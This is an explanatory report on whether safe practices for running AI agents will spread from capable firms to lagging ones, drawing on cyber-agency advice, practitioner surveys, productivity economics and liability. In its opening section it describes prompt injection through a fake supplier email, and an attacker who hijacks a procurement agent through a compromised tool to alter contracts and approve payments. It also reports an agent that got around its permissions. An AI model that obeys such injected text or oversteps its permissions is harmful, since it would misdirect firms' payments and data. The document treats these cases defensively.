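# Uneven firm capability and the spread of safe AI deployment practice

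## What it takes to run an AI agent safely, and which firms are in question

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as sending email or changing records, with limited human direction. Most current agents connect a large language model, the kind of system that also runs chatbots, to other programs such as a mailbox, a calendar or an accounting package. An agent can look up a customer's order, write a reply and send it, whereas a chatbot writes a reply and leaves a person to decide what to do with it.

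A deployer is a firm that uses an AI system in its own work, as distinct from the company that built the model or product. Someone with a company credit card can subscribe to a capable agent and connect it to the firm's email in an afternoon. The routines for running it safely are harder to acquire, because they consist largely of decisions each firm has to make about who may approve what, who checks the work, and who responds when something goes wrong. Authorities are still working out these routines too. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published practical advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had authorised. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the advice is interim and formal guidance is still in preparation.

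Some deployers have nevertheless learned to do this reasonably well. In this report, a leading adopter is a deployer with working routines for running agents safely. It may be a bank or an insurer with no connection to an AI laboratory. A lagging firm has management and operating routines well behind the best in its industry. Lagging firms are often small, but a large company with chaotic records and no clear lines of responsibility can be one too, and some very small firms are well run. The question is whether and how the practices of leading adopters will spread to lagging firms, a process economists call diffusion. Customers and suppliers also have a stake in this, because an agent in a careless firm handles their money and data.

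### An agent in a 30-person firm

Running an AI agent safely involves oversight, verification and incident handling. Oversight means limiting what the agent may do and having people who can watch it, approve its actions or stop it. Verification means checking the agent's output or actions against an independent source before relying on them. Incident handling means detecting a failure, stopping it, repairing the damage, reporting the failure and changing the routine that allowed it.

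A hypothetical wholesaler of catering equipment has 30 employees, including an office manager, a bookkeeper and an accounts clerk. The owner runs the business, and an outside contractor looks after the computers. The owner buys an agent and gives it access to the firm's email and invoicing.

Oversight starts with a written purpose. The owner states on one page that the agent answers questions about orders and stock and drafts invoices for delivered goods, and that it never makes payments, changes bank details, grants credit or deletes records. Without this page, small requests expand the agent's job until nobody can say what it is allowed to do, or tell a malfunction from an odd instruction. The owner has to write the page because these are business decisions. The same text can go into the agent's standing instructions, but a language model does not always follow instructions, and the NCSC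 tells firms not to rely on prompting alone, according to the technology news site DIGIT.

Minimum permissions make the page binding. The contractor creates a separate account for the agent that can only read the orders mailbox, see the stock list and create draft invoices. The main danger at this point is prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a message the agent will read. For example, an email that seems to come from a supplier might give a new account number and ask for payment the same day. A language model cannot reliably distinguish text it should obey from text it should only read. If the agent's account cannot access bank details, the attack may produce a foolish reply but cannot redirect a payment.

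The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other government cyber agencies, describes a similar scenario in a larger organisation. For convenience, the organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted account did everything. At the wholesaler, the office manager should therefore review the agent's permissions again whenever anyone connects it to something new.

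A firm cannot undo some actions, such as making a payment, deleting data without a copy, or emailing every customer. The agent may prepare these actions, but a person approves them. In this example, that person is the bookkeeper, who calls the supplier on the number already in the firm's files before accepting any change of bank details. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. This is sensible because an agent that has misread a situation may also misjudge whether it needs help. A less demanding arrangement is to let the agent act while someone watches and can step in, which is probably enough for replies about stock levels.

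Verification covers the work that nobody approves item by item. Each week the accounts clerk draws 20 of the agent's invoices at random and compares them with the delivery notes and the current price list, rather than with the agent's own summary, which may repeat the mistake. Sample checks catch repeated errors, such as using an old price list for a month, but are much less likely to catch rare ones. A sample of 20 has a 64% chance of containing at least one bad invoice if 5% of all invoices are wrong (1 − 0.95²⁰), but only an 18% chance if 1% are wrong. Actions that are rare but ruinous therefore need approval beforehand.

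The remaining steps prepare for failure:

- **Logs.** The contractor makes sure that the system records what the agent read, which tools it used and what it changed, in a place where the agent cannot edit the record. Logs do not prevent an error. They prevent the situation in which the firm knows that some invoices are wrong and cannot find out which.
- **A way to stop the agent.** The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" quickly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*. In the wholesaler this means that the office manager and at least one other person know how to disable the agent's account, and have tried it, so that a fault on a Saturday does not run until Monday.
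- **Backups.** The contractor keeps copies of the customer and invoice records and tests that they restore. A mass edit gone wrong then costs a morning. Backups cannot recall an email or a payment.
- **Review after a failure.** The owner sits down with whoever was involved, works out which permission or check would have stopped the problem, and changes it. Otherwise the firm repairs the damage and restarts the agent with the same fault.

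None of this work looks unusual, but it takes up the time of the same four or five people, who already have jobs. Official advice varies in how well it suits firms of this size. The six agencies wrote theirs for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and it includes measures such as cryptographic proof that an agent is running unmodified code, which the wholesaler could get only from a supplier. They also recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which arguably rules out invoicing. *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, from the accountancy body ICAEW, notes that the NCSC addressed its August advice to small and medium organisations as well as large ones. New Zealand's NCSC offers a small-business guide with a checklist, prepared with Australian partners, but it covers the risks of AI tools in general, such as data leaks, unreliable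 or manipulated outputs, and supply-chain weaknesses.

### What competent deployers do

Deployers that use agents regularly tend to keep them under close control. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their main figures come from the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use, with fewer answers to individual questions because respondents could skip them. Of 60 such systems, 68% carry out at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% carry out fewer than five. Of 31 respondents who described how they evaluate outputs, 74% use human reviewers (domain experts, operators or end users), and 52% use a second language model as a judge, often alongside human checks.

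Six of the teams interviewed let their agents read but not change anything. One of these agents diagnoses faults in live systems and proposes a plan, which human engineers carry out. Three more teams confine their agents to a sandbox, a sealed copy of the real environment. Teams that use a model as a judge send the cases it is unsure about to experts and also review a random sample of those it is confident about.

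Pan and colleagues recruited largely through professional networks and events for agent builders, and they present the study as a picture of the leading edge, so these numbers don't show what ordinary firms do. The study is also a year old, and models can now work unaided for much longer, so the step counts may well have risen. Even these teams said in interviews that they put correctness ahead of security, although 69% of the systems for which the survey has an answer retrieve confidential or sensitive data.

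A smaller study has similar findings on human review and reports its drawbacks more openly. For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software development. Seven of the companies had adopted only assistants that help programmers. Four gave agents bounded tasks, such as reviewing code or analysing logs, and one ran several agents together in a single workflow. All four companies with task agents required a human to verify the results, and one that works under safety regulation required two evaluators for code review. The interviewees trusted human review more than any automatic test, because code can run in a test and still not do what people wanted. But human review does not scale, and some interviewees feared they would lose their understanding of the code as AI produced it faster than people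 could read it. Seven of the 12 companies had more than 1,000 employees, and most of the interviewees were already interested in AI, so review is unlikely to be easier for the wholesaler.

### Handling an incident

Suppose the wholesaler's agent has been giving a trade discount to the wrong customers for three weeks. Someone first has to notice the error. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, even though those services had professional monitoring. A small firm is likely to rely on customers phoning to report a mistake, and those who paid too little may not do so.

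The next step is triage, which means deciding whether this is a real incident and how serious it is. The office manager stops the agent, and the contractor saves the logs before anything overwrites them. Sidhu and colleagues recommend preserving two kinds of evidence: the technical record of inputs, actions and changes in permissions, and the organisational record of who approved what and which safeguards were supposed to be in place. Their report template separates what the system did from what may have caused it, and lets the reporter mark dates as known, estimated or unknown, which helps when a firm is still guessing. They also point out that older high-risk industries record near misses, while AI has no widely used equivalent, so if a bookkeeper catches a false change of bank details, that near miss will probably go unrecorded.

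Repairing the damage from an agent's mistake and preventing a repeat are separate jobs. *AIR* (2026), a paper on automated incident response for agents, divides the response into detection, containment, recovery and eradication, which means writing a new rule that blocks the same failure in later runs. For the wholesaler, recovery means sending corrected invoices and letters explaining the error. Eradication might mean adding a rule that the agent reads discounts from the customer's record and cannot enter one itself.

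Organisations' public responses to failures are better documented than their private ones. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract responses from 9,705 entries in three databases of AI incidents, each entry represented by one news article. They classified the 6,893 entries that gave usable results. Depending on the database, 30% to 43% of those mention an investigation, and roughly 20% to 25% mention that someone restricted or withdrew the system or limited its use. For instance, after Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed internal data, the company revoked the access token and completed an internal investigation. Explicit denial or avoidance appears in 3% to 4% of entries. The figures omit fixes that firms don't make public, and failures such as a wholesaler misbilling its customers seldom make the news.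 Popchanovska and colleagues also recorded only what articles reported, without checking whether organisations carried out those responses.

### Having a rule and following it

That last gap recurs throughout this subject. A firm adopts a technology when it buys the agent and puts it to work. It adopts a practice when the owner requires the bookkeeper to confirm every change of bank details by telephone. It carries out the practice when the bookkeeper makes each call, even at five o'clock on a Friday with 40 requests waiting. A firm can adopt the technology without the practice, and many presumably do. It can also adopt the practice without carrying it out. This is paper compliance, in which the policy or certificate exists but the conduct it describes does not.

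Firms that intend to run agents safely can still fail to do so. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed had given its agent the same permissions as the person using it, but found that the agent could still get around them when tools or documents had conflicting permissions. That team could truthfully answer yes to a survey question about whether it has access controls. Evidence of what firms buy or what policies they have is therefore a weaker guide to safety than it seems, and evidence of what they do in practice is scarcer.

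People hold roughly four views on whether and how lagging firms will catch up. Some expect the gap to persist, because firms that have been slow to adopt other good management practices will be slow with this one too. Others expect it to close as firms suffer losses, copy careful rivals or lose business to them, or keep agents away from anything important out of caution. A third group looks to software suppliers, who could build in protections that are on unless a firm turns them off, so that firms need much less skill of their own. The rest think the law, insurers and large customers must require safe practice, because a careless firm does not pay for the part of the harm that falls on others.

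## The view that the gap between firms will persist

People who expect lagging firms to stay behind argue mostly from experience with other good practices. In most industries, someone worked out long ago how to keep accurate stock records or catch defects early, but many competitors who could have copied these methods never did. Almost all the evidence concerns productivity and management in general, and most of it predates AI agents, so it supports a forecast by analogy. It does cover a long period, though, and in several countries it includes nearly every firm with employees.

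### How far apart firms are

Labour productivity is the value a firm adds per worker. Value added is what the firm sells minus the goods and services it buys from others, so a firm with ten workers that sells £1.6 million of equipment and spends £1 million on purchases has a labour productivity of £60,000. The figure may be high because people work well together, or because the firm owns expensive machines. Multifactor productivity adjusts for the firm's capital, such as its machines. Economists often write a firm's value added as Y = A × Kᵃ × Lᵇ, where K is its capital and L its labour, and estimate a and b from data on firms in the same industry. Multifactor productivity is A, the part of value added that capital and labour do not explain. It reflects technology and management, but also brand, market power and luck.

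Economists often measure the spread in productivity between firms in an industry with the 90/10 ratio, which divides the productivity of the firm at the 90th percentile by that of the firm at the 10th. *The great dispersion in energy productivity between firms* (De Lyon and Dechezleprêtre, 2025) found an average ratio of five for labour productivity within narrowly defined industries in nine countries.

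For energy productivity (output per unit of energy), De Lyon and Dechezleprêtre found a ratio of 20, with no sign that it is narrowing. This figure may be the better guide to agent safety, because managers can overlook wasted energy, like unchecked work, for years while the business carries on. They calculate that if the least productive firms rose just to the 25th percentile, total energy use would fall by almost half for the same output. Energy prices, competition and access to finance account for part of the spread, so ignorance does not explain all of it.

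*Labour productivity patterns across firm sizes*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 2026, gives a somewhat larger figure for labour productivity. On average across 15 countries, the most productive tenth of firms are about seven times as productive as the least productive tenth. This comparison includes the extremes that a 90/10 ratio leaves out, which probably explains much of the difference.

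### Leaders have pulled away

The gap has also grown. *The Best versus the Rest* (Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, 2019) uses company accounts from 24 countries to compare the most productive 5% of firms in each industry, across all the countries combined, with the other firms. Between 2001 and 2013, labour productivity in the leading group rose by about 2.8% a year in manufacturing and 3.6% in services, compared with 0.6% and 0.4% among the rest. At those rates, the ratio of the leading group's productivity to that of the rest grew by about 30% in manufacturing and nearly 50% in services over the twelve years.

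They also measured catch-up by estimating how strongly a firm's distance behind the leaders predicts its growth in the following year. That link weakened by almost 30% between the late 1990s and the early 2010s. Leading firms also kept their places more often. Among leading service firms in 2001–2003, 48% had been in the leading group a year earlier, and by 2011–2013, 55% had. Many firms still move in and out of the group.

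The cause is less certain. Andrews and colleagues suspect that digital technology lets the best firms serve a huge market at little extra cost, while other firms struggle to build the skills and organisation they need to follow. Weak competition also seems to matter, and if it does, policy can change the gap. The gap grew more in service industries where governments had done less to open up the market, and in a simulation, slow reform accounted for about 40% of the widening in the industries examined.

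This study leaves out firms that averaged 20 employees or fewer, and its data end in 2014. The OECD has cruder figures for later years, based on sales per person in current prices. In 2024, firms with fewer than 250 people were 65% as productive as larger ones, on average across 33 countries, down from 70.5% in 2013.

In *Last but Not Least*, Berlingieri, Calligaris and colleagues (2024) studied the least productive 40% of firms in each industry in 13 countries between 1995 and 2014. These firms employed almost 30% of the workers and produced less than 12% of the output. The bottom tenth had about six employees on average and a fifth of the median firm's productivity.

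Laggards that survive tend to catch up, and those furthest behind grow fastest, but they catch up more slowly in digital industries. They close an estimated 22% or so of the labour productivity gap per year in less digital industries and 16% in digital-intensive ones. For multifactor productivity, the figures are 17% and 9%. Catch-up is also slower in industries that employ more highly skilled people. Berlingieri and colleagues explain this by absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge and use it. A laggard in a digital industry needs more of this ability, and has to compete with better-paying firms for the people who could provide it. This disadvantage is generally larger in countries where many workers' education does not match their jobs, and where small firms pay much more than large ones to borrow.

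Errors in the data make the gap between firms look wider and catch-up look faster than they really are. Economists rarely observe a firm's own prices, so they adjust its revenue by the average prices in its industry, which makes a new firm that undercuts its rivals look less productive than it is. A firm that had a bad year also lands near the bottom, and its recovery the next year looks like catch-up even if it has learned nothing. These errors affect the comparison between digital and other industries less, unless they differ between the two.

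### How a gap can last while every firm improves

Lagging firms can learn something every year and still never catch up. Suppose they close a fraction λ of the gap each year, while the leaders advance by s points:

next year's gap = (1 − λ) × this year's gap + s

The gap stops changing when the amount the laggards make up, λ × gap, equals the leaders' advance, s. It therefore settles at s/λ.

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that λ is 0.1, so laggards close a tenth of the gap each year. If the leaders advance by 2 points a year, the gap settles at 20 points. If they advance by 6, it settles at 60. If the leaders speed up from 2 points a year to 6 when the gap is 20, it grows to 24 after one year, 27.6 after two and about 46 after ten. When the gap nears 60, the laggards are improving by almost 6 points a year, up from 2, even though they are almost three times as far behind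 as before.

Berlingieri and colleagues derive a fuller version of this relation from a model of economic growth. The model predicts that productivity will vary more widely in industries where catch-up is slower, and their data fit this prediction. Their two catch-up speeds for labour productivity imply that, if the leaders advanced at the same pace in both groups, the gap would settle about 40% wider in digital industries than in others.

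Unlike the gap in points, the delay in years does not depend on how fast the leaders advance. With λ at 0.1, laggards end up ten years behind the leaders, whether the leaders advance by 2 points a year or by 6. Fast progress in AI would not lengthen that delay, but it would make the delay more dangerous if agents became able to do much more damage in the meantime. If the routines for running an agent safely stayed as they are now, laggards would reach today's best practice in about a decade, and the remaining gap would then matter little. So for the danger to last, the necessary standard must also keep rising. That seems likely, since firms are giving agents longer tasks and wider access, but nobody knows what λ is for these routines.

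### Scoring management

Productivity figures do not show how a firm is managed, so economists have also tried to measure management directly. In the World Management Survey, which began in the early 2000s, trained interviewers telephone plant managers and ask open questions, such as how they track production and what happened the last time something went wrong. The interviewers then score 18 practices from 1 to 5 against a written guide. They do not know how well the firm has performed, and the managers do not know about the scoring.

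In the Management and Organizational Practices Survey, managers fill in a questionnaire themselves, often for a national statistical office. A firm's management score, from 0 to 1, is its average over 16 practices for monitoring performance, setting targets and managing staff. A firm scores higher if its staff routinely record a fixed set of production figures than if the plant manager asks for figures when a problem comes to mind. A questionnaire is cheap enough to send to tens of thousands of firms, but a manager can truthfully list ten indicators that nobody looks at. An interviewer can check for this by asking when somebody last used them.

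*The international empirics of management* (Scur, Ohlmacher and colleagues, 2024) compiles questionnaire results for manufacturers in 14 countries, including 35,000 observations from the United States. Management scores vary widely within every country, even in the United States, where competition is strong. In all the countries, firms with higher scores tend to do better on measures such as productivity, profit, exports and size. These correlations do not show that better management causes success, because successful firms may also be able to afford better management. However, other work, including an experiment with Indian textile plants, suggests that management does improve performance.

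The link between management quality and firm size is much stronger in Denmark and the United States than in Pakistan or Russia. Scur and colleagues suggest that competition moves workers towards better-managed firms, and that protected markets, red tape and corruption hinder this movement, leaving more of the workforce in badly managed firms. The Russian sample includes only firms with 25 to 250 employees, so the comparison is less exact.

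A survey at a single date cannot show how long a particular firm stays badly managed. But none of these practices is new or secret, and if firms copied them quickly, this much variation would be hard to explain.

### Why firms fail to copy a known practice

Some managers do not know that their firm is behind. When World Management Survey interviewers asked managers to rate their own firm's management, the ratings had little relation to the firm's productivity. Managers could easily make the same mistake with an AI agent. An owner whose agent has run for six months without a visible accident cannot easily tell whether the firm's controls are good or it has been lucky, and a firm that rarely checks the agent's work will find few of its errors.

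Other firms copy one part of a practice that only works as a whole. At the catering wholesaler, having the bookkeeper approve every payment does little good if the agent can change the bank details behind it. Logs don't help if nobody has time to read them. An owner who tries a single control pays for it, sees little benefit, and may reasonably conclude that the others aren't worth the trouble. Economists call practices complementary when each one makes the others more valuable. Such practices are hard to adopt gradually, which is how a busy firm would prefer to adopt them.

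The economists Robert Gibbons and Rebecca Henderson emphasise trust. Many good routines depend on "relational contracts", informal understandings that no court could enforce but that people honour because they expect to keep working together. Toyota lets assembly workers pull a cord when they see a defect, which can stop the line. A rival could install the cord in a week, but its workers will pull it only if they believe that nobody will punish them for the lost output and understand which problems justify a stop. Gibbons and Henderson call these the problems of credibility and clarity. Both take time to solve, because staff come to believe a promise by watching a manager keep it when doing so loses the firm money. An office manager deciding whether to switch off an AI agent on the busiest day of the month also needs to believe that nobody will punish them for the lost work.

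Finally, a practice may leave the people who have to carry it out worse off. The best evidence for this comes from two randomised experiments in Pakistan.

### The soccer-ball makers of Sialkot

The city of Sialkot makes about 30 million soccer balls a year. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, counted 135 firms there, making similar balls by similar methods. A standard ball has 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels, which a cutter stamps out of sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. Pentagons don't fit together as neatly as hexagons, and experienced cutters wasted 20% to 24% of each sheet they cut into pentagons. The researchers paid a consultant $4,125 to find an improvement, but the consultant found none. One of the researchers then noticed a better layout in a YouTube video of a Chinese factory and helped design a new die,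 which cuts about 272 pentagons from a sheet instead of 250.

The die clearly benefited owners. Even if a firm paid its cutters for twice as much time on the pentagons, the die would reduce total costs by about 0.8% at the median firm, in an industry with profit margins of around 8%. The median saving was $413 a month, and a typical firm that bought the die and made the related changes would recover the cost in 43 days.

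In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms. They demonstrated it at each one until the firm's own cutter could get 272 pentagons from a sheet, which never took more than three sheets. Another 18 firms received $300 in cash, the value of the die, and 79 received nothing. The researchers expected the 35 firms to adopt the die quickly and planned to study how it spread to the others. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had used it to make more than 1,000 balls, the threshold for counting as an adopter. One of the 79 firms that received nothing had also passed that threshold, but none of the 18 that received cash had.

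The researchers asked 18 of the firms that had the die why they were not using it. Ten said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling. More than 90% of firms in the city paid cutters by the piece, and the new die slowed them down, at least while they were learning. The owner would keep the savings on material while the cutter earned less. Some cutters therefore told the owner that the die was no good. One told the researchers privately that he got 10 to 12 extra pieces from a sheet, then told the owner it was "only 2 to 4". The early adopter among the 79 firms, one of the largest in the city, paid its cutters a monthly salary with a bonus. It eventually bought 40 of the dies.

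It made sense for owners to listen to the cutters, even though the cutters had a stake in the answer. Atkin and colleagues point out that cutters know the tools best and that their advice is often sound. The cutter and the owner want the same thing if a tool is useless or if it speeds up the work. The advice misleads only when a tool saves the owner money but slows the cutter down, and owners had little reason to expect a tool like that.

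The researchers tested this explanation in September 2013 at the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business. They reminded all 31 about the die and offered another demonstration. At 15 of the firms, they also explained the conflict over pay to the owner and offered one cutter and one printer a bonus of about a month's earnings for showing the owner that they could use the die well. The other 16 firms were the comparison group. Each group included 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of the 13 offered the bonus had adopted it. None of the 13 in the comparison group had, though one did later.

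These numbers are small, but when the researchers compared the result with every possible way of assigning the firms to the two groups, the difference in the first six months was as large as any assignment could have produced. The evidence was weaker about a year after the offer, once the comparison firm had adopted the die. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the bonus from that of the explanation, because the same owners got both. Atkin and colleagues make a good case that the money did more than cover the cost of switching. On cost alone, turning down the die would have made sense for about nine in ten of the firms that did so only if they faced interest rates of roughly 14% a month or more. Firms reported rates of between 9% and 25% a year.

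An earlier change in the same city had gone much more smoothly. In 1994, firms began using a die that cut two pentagons at a time and made the cutters faster. All 14 owners who could remember how long it took said they had adopted it within six months of hearing about it, and 23 of 24 recalled no resistance from cutters.

Owners could have changed the pay scheme for the new die. When the researchers asked why they had not, six of 18 said workers would expect further incentives in future. Others thought the payments would seem unfair, or had not thought of them. The cutters mostly felt it was not their place to suggest a change. The researchers concluded that employees probably need to expect a share of the gains, according to *Organizational Barriers to Adoption of New Technology* (2015), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

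An AI agent resembles the 1994 die because it speeds up the work of the person using it. The checks on the agent are more like the 2012 die, because they protect the owner but slow the bookkeeper down. The owner will ask the bookkeeper whether the checks are worth the trouble, and a bookkeeper who is judged by how quickly the invoices go out may not answer honestly. Agents could then spread quickly while the routines for using them safely spread slowly, even within the same firm. But a single bonus of a month's pay made a large difference in Sialkot, so this obstacle may be fairly cheap to remove once an owner understands it. It is harder to understand with agents because the owner of the wholesaler cannot count the frauds that the checks prevented, as an owner in Sialkot could count the extra pentagons.

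### Which laggards stay behind

Small firms can still be capable. According to the OECD, about 95% of the variation in labour productivity within an industry is between firms of similar size. Firms at the 75th percentile of their size group are more than twice as productive as those at the 25th. Highly productive firms with two to four workers can outperform the median firm with 20 to 49 workers, while the bottom quarter of firms with 250 or more workers are less productive than that median firm. The gap between firms may still persist, but customers will learn little from a supplier's headcount about whether it can be trusted with an agent.

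In the seven countries for which Berlingieri and colleagues have data on age, younger laggards catch up considerably faster. Their estimates imply that a group of laggards averaging ten years old closes about 18% of the labour-productivity gap each year, while a group averaging fifteen closes about 13%. Many firms at the bottom are there because they are new and still learning. A new firm may also find safe routines easier to adopt because it has no old ones to undo. But these figures cover only firms that survive from one year to the next, and new firms keep replacing those that improve or close. Customers can therefore keep meeting about as many inexperienced firms as before, even when individual firms improve quickly.

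Slow adoption can also end in complete adoption. Atkin and colleagues cite a 1961 study by Edwin Mansfield, which found that it took more than ten years for half of the major American iron and steel firms to adopt technologies such as the by-product coke oven, though all of them eventually did. The precedent is less encouraging for a routine that a small firm must keep up every week, because those were large firms buying equipment whose advantages they could measure.

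The largest uncertainty is whether productivity is a good stand-in for safety. The two probably go together to some extent, since clear responsibilities and accurate records help with both. But a fast-growing firm with high sales per worker may give an agent access to everything because nobody wants to slow down. An old family business whose owner signs every payment by hand would look unproductive in the statistics, yet an agent there would have few chances to lose money.

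## The view that losses, competition and caution will spread safe practice

Optimists expect lagging firms to adopt safe practice mainly out of self-interest. An AI agent that pays the wrong supplier or deletes the order book costs its owner money, so owners will either learn to control agents or give them nothing important to do. An owner who signs every payment by hand, for example, is unlikely to let an agent near the bank account. Firms that run agents well will also make fewer mistakes and take customers from firms that run them badly. The slow spread of good management matters less on this view, because a firm too disorganised to supervise an agent is probably also too disorganised to connect it to many of its systems.

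### Caution and the market

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broad version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because firms have to reorganise before they benefit much from a new technology. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people.

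On this view, adoption should be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor helped collect about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their future, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most of these systems rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, since it is harder to foresee how a complex model will behave outside its tests. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis from the hospital software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That input revealed the diagnosis in old records, but with real patients it came too late to help. The example supports their point about complex models, but it counts against the idea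 that caution protects people, because hospitals were already using the tool.

They are fairly confident about deployers' incentives. They give deployers and developers the main responsibility for preventing accidents, and think that in many cases the market will give these firms enough reason to do so. "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense," they write. They also expect firms to try a system on minor tasks first, so a system that lacks common sense will fail long before anyone trusts it with major ones.

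They do not expect a person to approve everything an AI system does. That would lose most of the benefit of automation, so either the approver would start approving actions without checking them or a less safe rival would win the business. They put more hope in periodic audits, monitoring that alerts a person when something looks wrong, minimum permissions, and software that makes actions reversible. The catering wholesaler's bookkeeper, who approves only the few actions that nobody can undo, fits this advice. But they also concede that competition sometimes favours the less careful firm. Which firm it favours depends on how much a control slows the work and whether customers notice when it is missing.

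Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation to fill the gaps that the market leaves. American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators and mines all had periods when companies competed by neglecting safety. This was possible because other people bore much of the cost of accidents, and because workers and customers could not easily judge how safe a company was. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, this kind of competition ends once regulation makes companies bear the cost, whether through inspections, liability for harm, or labels and certificates that let customers compare companies.

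Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of a market that rewards care is self-driving cars. By their account in 2025, Waymo had a cautious culture, the best safety record and the strongest business. Cruise had expanded more aggressively and was about to shut down, and Uber had been forced to sell its notoriously lax self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety caused much of this difference. The sample is small, though, and regulation also played a part, since Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence. Their counterexample is social media. Researchers still disagree about which harms recommendation algorithms cause, so the companies suffer less when they are careless.

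An agent's failures can resemble either case. A customer who gets a wrong invoice from the wholesaler's agent knows whom to phone. But if the agent leaks the customer list, customers may receive convincing fake invoices six months later and never learn where the fraudsters got their names.

### Hybrid corn and the S-curve

Economists have an older account of how useful practices spread without anyone requiring them. In 1957 Zvi Griliches studied hybrid corn, a type of seed that gave American farmers higher yields. In each area, the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed rose slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approached a ceiling. Griliches described this S-shaped curve with a logistic function:

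share of land at time t = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here K is the ceiling, b sets the speed, and a moves the whole curve earlier or later. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/b years, which is 4.4 years if b is 1 and 11 years if b is 0.4. Iowa's farmers took roughly four years. Farmers in the South generally took longer, and the ceiling there was often lower. Griliches found that profit explained much of the difference. Farmers switched faster, and in greater numbers, where hybrid seed raised their earnings more. Profit also influenced the starting date, because seed companies first developed varieties for the areas where they expected the best sales.

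The curve has this shape if people copy each other, because there are few users to copy at the start and few people left to persuade at the end. In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers found the same pattern in many other fields and called the last 16% to adopt "laggards". On this account, laggards differ from earlier adopters mainly in when they adopt.

AI agents themselves may well spread like this, but the routines for running them safely are less likely to. Rogers argued that an innovation spreads faster if people can try it on a small scale and see the results. A farmer could plant a few rows of hybrid corn beside the ordinary kind and compare them at harvest. Weekly checks on an agent allow no such comparison, because the owner cannot count the accidents they prevent. Rogers called such practices preventive innovations and observed that they tend to spread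 slowly.

How many firms eventually adopt a safe practice matters as much as how quickly it spreads. Some farmers never planted hybrid seed because it was not profitable on their land. If profit drives imitation, a safety control will spread only among firms that gain from it, however long the others have to observe it. How many firms gain depends on who bears the loss when an AI agent fails.

### Who pays when an agent fails

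Suppose a control costs a firm $20,000 a year, mostly in staff time. It prevents a failure that has a 5% chance of happening each year and would cost the firm $100,000 and other people $1 million. The $1 million is an external cost, meaning harm from a firm's failure that others bear and the firm does not pay for. On average, the control saves the firm 5% of $100,000, or $5,000 a year, so an owner who looks only at the firm's accounts will decline it. Across everyone affected, it saves 5% of $1.1 million, or $55,000 a year, which is well above the $20,000 it costs.

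If the firm had to pay for all the harm, and could, it would expect to save the full $55,000 and would buy the control. But if it has only $200,000 in assets, it cannot lose more than that, whatever a court awards. Its expected loss is then at most 5% of $200,000, or $10,000 a year, so it declines again, and if the harm occurs, other people bear $900,000 of it. People who cannot pay for the harm they may cause have too little reason to prevent it, which the legal economist Steven Shavell named the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

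| Situation | Most the firm can lose | Average yearly loss | Buys the $20,000 control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays only for its own loss | $100,000 | $5,000 | No |
| Pays for all harm, with ample assets | $1,100,000 | $55,000 | Yes |
| Pays for all harm, with assets of $200,000 | $200,000 | $10,000 | No |

At a 5% risk, the firm buys the control only if a failure would cost it more than $400,000. A rich firm will therefore buy it only if it expects to pay at least 30% of other people's losses on top of its own. It may pay less than that, because victims first have to notice the harm, trace it to the firm and decide that a lawsuit is worth the trouble. Even with ample assets and full liability, an owner who puts the chance of failure at 1% expects to lose only $11,000 a year and will decline a control that is worth having. Managers who misjudge how well their own firm is run, as many did in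 the World Management Survey, could easily make this mistake.

Owners are often more careful than this arithmetic implies. Someone who has spent 20 years building a business may be willing to pay $20,000 to avoid a 5% chance of losing it. Some owners could also lose their homes, which they have pledged against the firm's loans, and a firm that relies on repeat customers could lose future sales. An indebted start-up with little to lose has an incentive to be less careful.

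Many controls are also cheaper than the one in the example. If that control cost $4,000 a year, the firm would buy it out of self-interest, even if it faced no liability. Setting up a separate account with limited permissions may take a contractor an afternoon, whereas sample checks take up staff time every week. The optimistic view is more convincing for controls that are set up once than for those that need regular work.

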